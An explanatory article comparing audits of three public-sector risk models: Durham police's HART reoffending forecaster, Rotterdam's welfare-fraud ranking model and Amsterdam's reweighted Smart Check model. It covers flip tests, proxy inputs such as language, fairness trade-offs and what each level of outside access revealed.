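Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported the accuracy of forecasts for people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was correct 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Fair Trials compared HART's accuracy to flipping a coin, which is a little unfair because each forecast had three possible outcomes. But the officers did almost as well without the model. HART's clearest advantage was in its low-risk forecasts, of which 79% were correct, compared with 67% of the officers'.

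Kent and colleagues argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none, because the alternative is human judgement, which has its own biases and is harder to check. Durham's comparison offers some support for this, but it does not cover whether HART or the officers treated groups more equally. Kent and colleagues also recommend that people other than a tool's developers assess it. Urwin was a senior manager at Durham Constabulary and Barnes supervised her thesis, although she reported the large fall in accuracy for serious offenders.

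Fair Trials learned through a freedom of information request that Durham had used HART 22,265 times on 12,200 people and had rated suspects as high risk 3,292 times. Durham did not disclose how many of these people faced charges or joined Checkpoint, so nobody outside the force can tell how often a forecast affected a prosecution. Thompson reports that the force stopped using HART in September 2020, while Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues give 2021. Durham said it stopped because of the resources needed to keep the model up to date and meet ethical and legal requirements.

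### Rotterdam's welfare investigations

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some only had to produce documents, but investigators searched the homes of others. Even small errors could lead to benefit cuts or demands for repayment.

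Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent nearly two years obtaining the materials for an audit. The model was a boosted ensemble of 500 trees with up to nine questions each. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city released the source code, the list of inputs and their importance, its own evaluations and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found real records, without names or postcodes, in the code behind the charts. The city said it had disclosed these records by accident.

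The records did not include the outcomes of past investigations, so the reporters could find out whom the model flagged but not whether the flags were correct.

### Real groups and altered copies

Lighthouse Reports ran two tests. In the first, the reporters scored everyone in the training data and compared real groups, such as men and women. They counted a person as flagged if their score was in the top tenth, the cut-off the city used in its own code. This comparison gives the demographic parity gap, except that here being flagged is the unfavourable result.

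For the other test, they made copies of the data and altered one characteristic for everybody. In one copy all the people were men and in another all were women, while everything else stayed the same. The reporters ran both copies through the model and compared the scores. This is a flip test on the whole data set, and the groups are equal if

$$P(d=1\mid G=1,C=c)=P(d=1\mid G=0,C=c),$$

where $d=1$ means that the model flags the person, $G$ is the group and $C$ stands for all the other characteristics. The lender's tree in the loan example would fail the first test, with a gap of 0.35, and pass the second.

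Some inputs depend on others, so the reporters had to change them together. For example, a parent must have at least one child, and the code and data contained more than 130 such rules. For numerical inputs, the reporters used exact values, such as 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days at the current address. A range might have fallen on both sides of a cut-off in one of the trees and blurred the result.

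| Characteristic | Real groups | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost 2 times as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Being a parent | Almost 1.7 times the overall rate | 1.09 times the overall rate, with one child |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher, and 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |

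Parenthood itself explained only a small part of why the model flagged so many parents. Most of the difference came from other facts that are more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. An auditor who had run only the altered copies would have concluded that the model put parents at little disadvantage.

Gender shows the opposite pattern. The model raised women's scores for being women, but other characteristics partly offset the increase. When the reporters also ran their tests on artificial records that resembled the training data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, although changing a person's gender to female still raised the score. The overall rates alone would therefore have shown no disadvantage for women.

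### Language and age

About 20 of the inputs concerned language. When the reporters changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Failing the language requirement alone had a smaller effect, which is a practical reason to change related inputs together. Another input recorded the person's language as one of 265 codes. Many people had the code 0, which the city could not explain, and the model flagged them disproportionately often.

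Language matters legally because it is a proxy for ethnic origin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, has found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin. Rotterdam's court of audit had also warned about the input for fluency in Dutch. The list of inputs was enough to raise both concerns without examining the trees.

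Age ranked first in the city's importance scores, at nearly three times the importance of the next input. Importance scores do not show whether the young or the old are worse off. The reporters altered age in the copies and found that younger people got higher scores, and that age alone could move the average from 0.45 to 0.559. Although age was the model's most important input, the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size as the training data would have had about 880.

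### Combined profiles

In a tree model, the effect of one characteristic may depend on a person's other characteristics. Being a woman raised the average score by 0.022 for people without children and by 0.018 for those with children. The reporters could not test every combination of the 315 inputs, so they built a few profiles from their interviews and from the inputs that had raised scores individually.

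Mothers with money problems were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite characteristics. The widest gap was between a migrant mother and a single Dutch man. The mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the migrant mother's characteristics, over 26% exceeded the cut-off. Scores in the training data were higher than those of ordinary recipients, and nearly 50% exceeded a cut-off estimated for the real population.

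For these ratios, the reporters chose characteristics they already knew would raise the score and compared them with their opposites, so a factor of five describes the model's extremes, not a typical difference between migrants and other people. Some of the altered people were also unlikely to exist, such as someone over 60 with a young child, a problem that shuffling columns shares. But the basic result for gender does not depend on the profiles, and the reporters' other cut-offs gave much the same results as the top tenth.

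### What the missing outcomes would have settled

An accurate model would flag young people at a higher rate if they broke the rules more often. To check whether the higher rate was an error, the reporters would have needed to know who in each group had broken a rule. They could then have compared how often the model flagged innocent men and innocent women.

Even those outcomes would have been a poor guide if they came from ordinary investigations. The city had chosen some of the people in the training data at random, but others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Lighthouse Reports therefore wanted outcomes for the randomly chosen people, but did not know who they were.

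The city's own documents showed that the model was only 50% better at finding rule-breakers than choosing people at random. With a random success rate of 21%, that would mean finding a problem in about 32% of investigations. "Fraud" in the data also included honest mistakes. The unequal rates are harder to justify because the people flagged bore the burden of investigation for a fairly small gain in accuracy.

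Rotterdam's code already included a script to check whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth. The city's handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Running it once would have tested for the difference by age, though not by language.

The city said other internal checks had found bias, and that it had changed the inputs four times before withdrawing the model in 2021. It accepted the reporters' general findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The reporters' findings apply to the version used in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and about 70% of the inputs were the same in the version from 2017 and 2018.

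### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications for a closer look, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find more mistakes among them. It was an EBM, which adds up a readable contribution from each feature, and it used only 15 features. None was gender, ethnic background or another protected attribute. The model used information about housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for it in the Dutch Algorithm Register. A staff member checked each flagged application before a full investigation began.

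The city gave the reporters its code and documents immediately when they asked, according to their account in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it agreed to run the reporters' tests itself and send back the totals. The totals showed how many people in each group the model had flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, passed correctly and passed wrongly.

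The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the original model's results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
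| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for people without Dutch nationality. The last row shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The results differ because staff thought a smaller share of applications from Dutch people worth investigating. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share that needed no investigation, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others, so 47% and 60% did.

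Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It argued that needless investigations harm people, so every group should bear that burden equally. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

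Caseworkers were also biased, but in different ways. Without the model, they were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed slightly less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Overall, the original model was worse for vulnerable groups than the process it was supposed to improve.

### Reweighting the training data

The city then changed the weights of past applications in the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite for applications that had not deserved investigation.

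An invented example shows why this works. Suppose that past investigators judged 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 40 of 100 Western ones to be worth investigating. In the non-Western group, the 60 are weighted to count as 50 and the other 40 to count as 50. In the Western group, the 40 are weighted to count as 50 and the other 60 to count as 50. Half of each group is then worth investigating in the weighted data. Nationality no longer predicts the investigators' judgment, so a feature that was useful only because it carried information about nationality no longer helps the algorithm predict it.

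On the earlier applications, the method nearly eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were mistakes grew considerably. The city had corrected only for nationality, and full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, were left at a greater disadvantage.

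When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a model cannot normally have both scores that mean the same in each group and equal error rates, as Kent and colleagues explain. Lighthouse Reports goes somewhat too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, because improving one measure does not always make another worse. A perfect model would have flagged 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others, a smaller gap than the original model's, and would have wrongly flagged nobody. Amsterdam faced a hard choice because its model made many mistakes and reweighting mostly moved them from one group to another.

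### The pilot

In the summer of 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports gives the pilot's dates as June to August, but the register entry gives them as April to July. Applicants with Dutch nationality were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than those without it, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and they were about as likely to find a problem as before. In November 2023, the city announced that it was abandoning the model.

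The model prompted too many investigations because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. It therefore overestimated how common problems were. The city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the cut-off of 0.56. The reversal by nationality is harder to explain. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier test, or staff may have judged them differently, and the city admitted that its labels were partly subjective. Some of the change may also be due to chance, since the pilot was short.

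An EBM's curves do not change after training, so the reweighted model had the same 15 features and the same contributions when it looked fair on the old applications and unfair on the new ones. Reading the curves more carefully would not have revealed the reversal, because it depended on who applied and what investigators found.

The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but doesn't explain why. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it identifies applications worth investigating better than staff do. The first claim roughly matches the results of reweighting on the earlier applications, but the pilot contradicted it for nationality. The pilot also gave little support to the second claim. The entry still says the city will evaluate the method once the pilot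 ends.

### What each kind of access revealed

| | Durham | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Forest of 509 trees | 500 boosted trees | EBM |
| Inputs | 34 | 315 | 15 |
| What outsiders had | List of inputs, overall accuracy | Code, model file, records without outcomes | Code, documents, right and wrong flags by group |
| Main evidence of a problem | Postcode inputs, many false high-risk forecasts | Unequal flags, including after changing one characteristic | Unequal errors, which reversed in the pilot |
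| Still unknown | Errors by ethnicity or sex | Errors by group | Why the bias reversed |

None of the main findings came from following paths through trees. The lists of inputs showed that Durham used postcodes and Rotterdam used language and gender, but this only gave auditors grounds for suspicion. Reporters learned the size of the effects in Rotterdam by running the model on people's records. They could have done the same with a model whose structure nobody could read, as long as it returned a score for each record.

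Rotterdam disclosed more than Amsterdam in one way, because the reporters could run its model as often as they liked. Amsterdam did not release its records but provided outcomes by group, so the reporters could examine wrongful flags there but not in Rotterdam. Wrongful flags are probably the more important question for a person facing a needless investigation. The best arrangement would let an auditor both alter an applicant's characteristics and check the results of real investigations.

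A weakness of Amsterdam's method is that the reporters had to trust the city's calculations. They saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely agreed with internal reports. However, the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. A city that saved the exact data, code and model behind each published figure could use them to run an outsider's tests.
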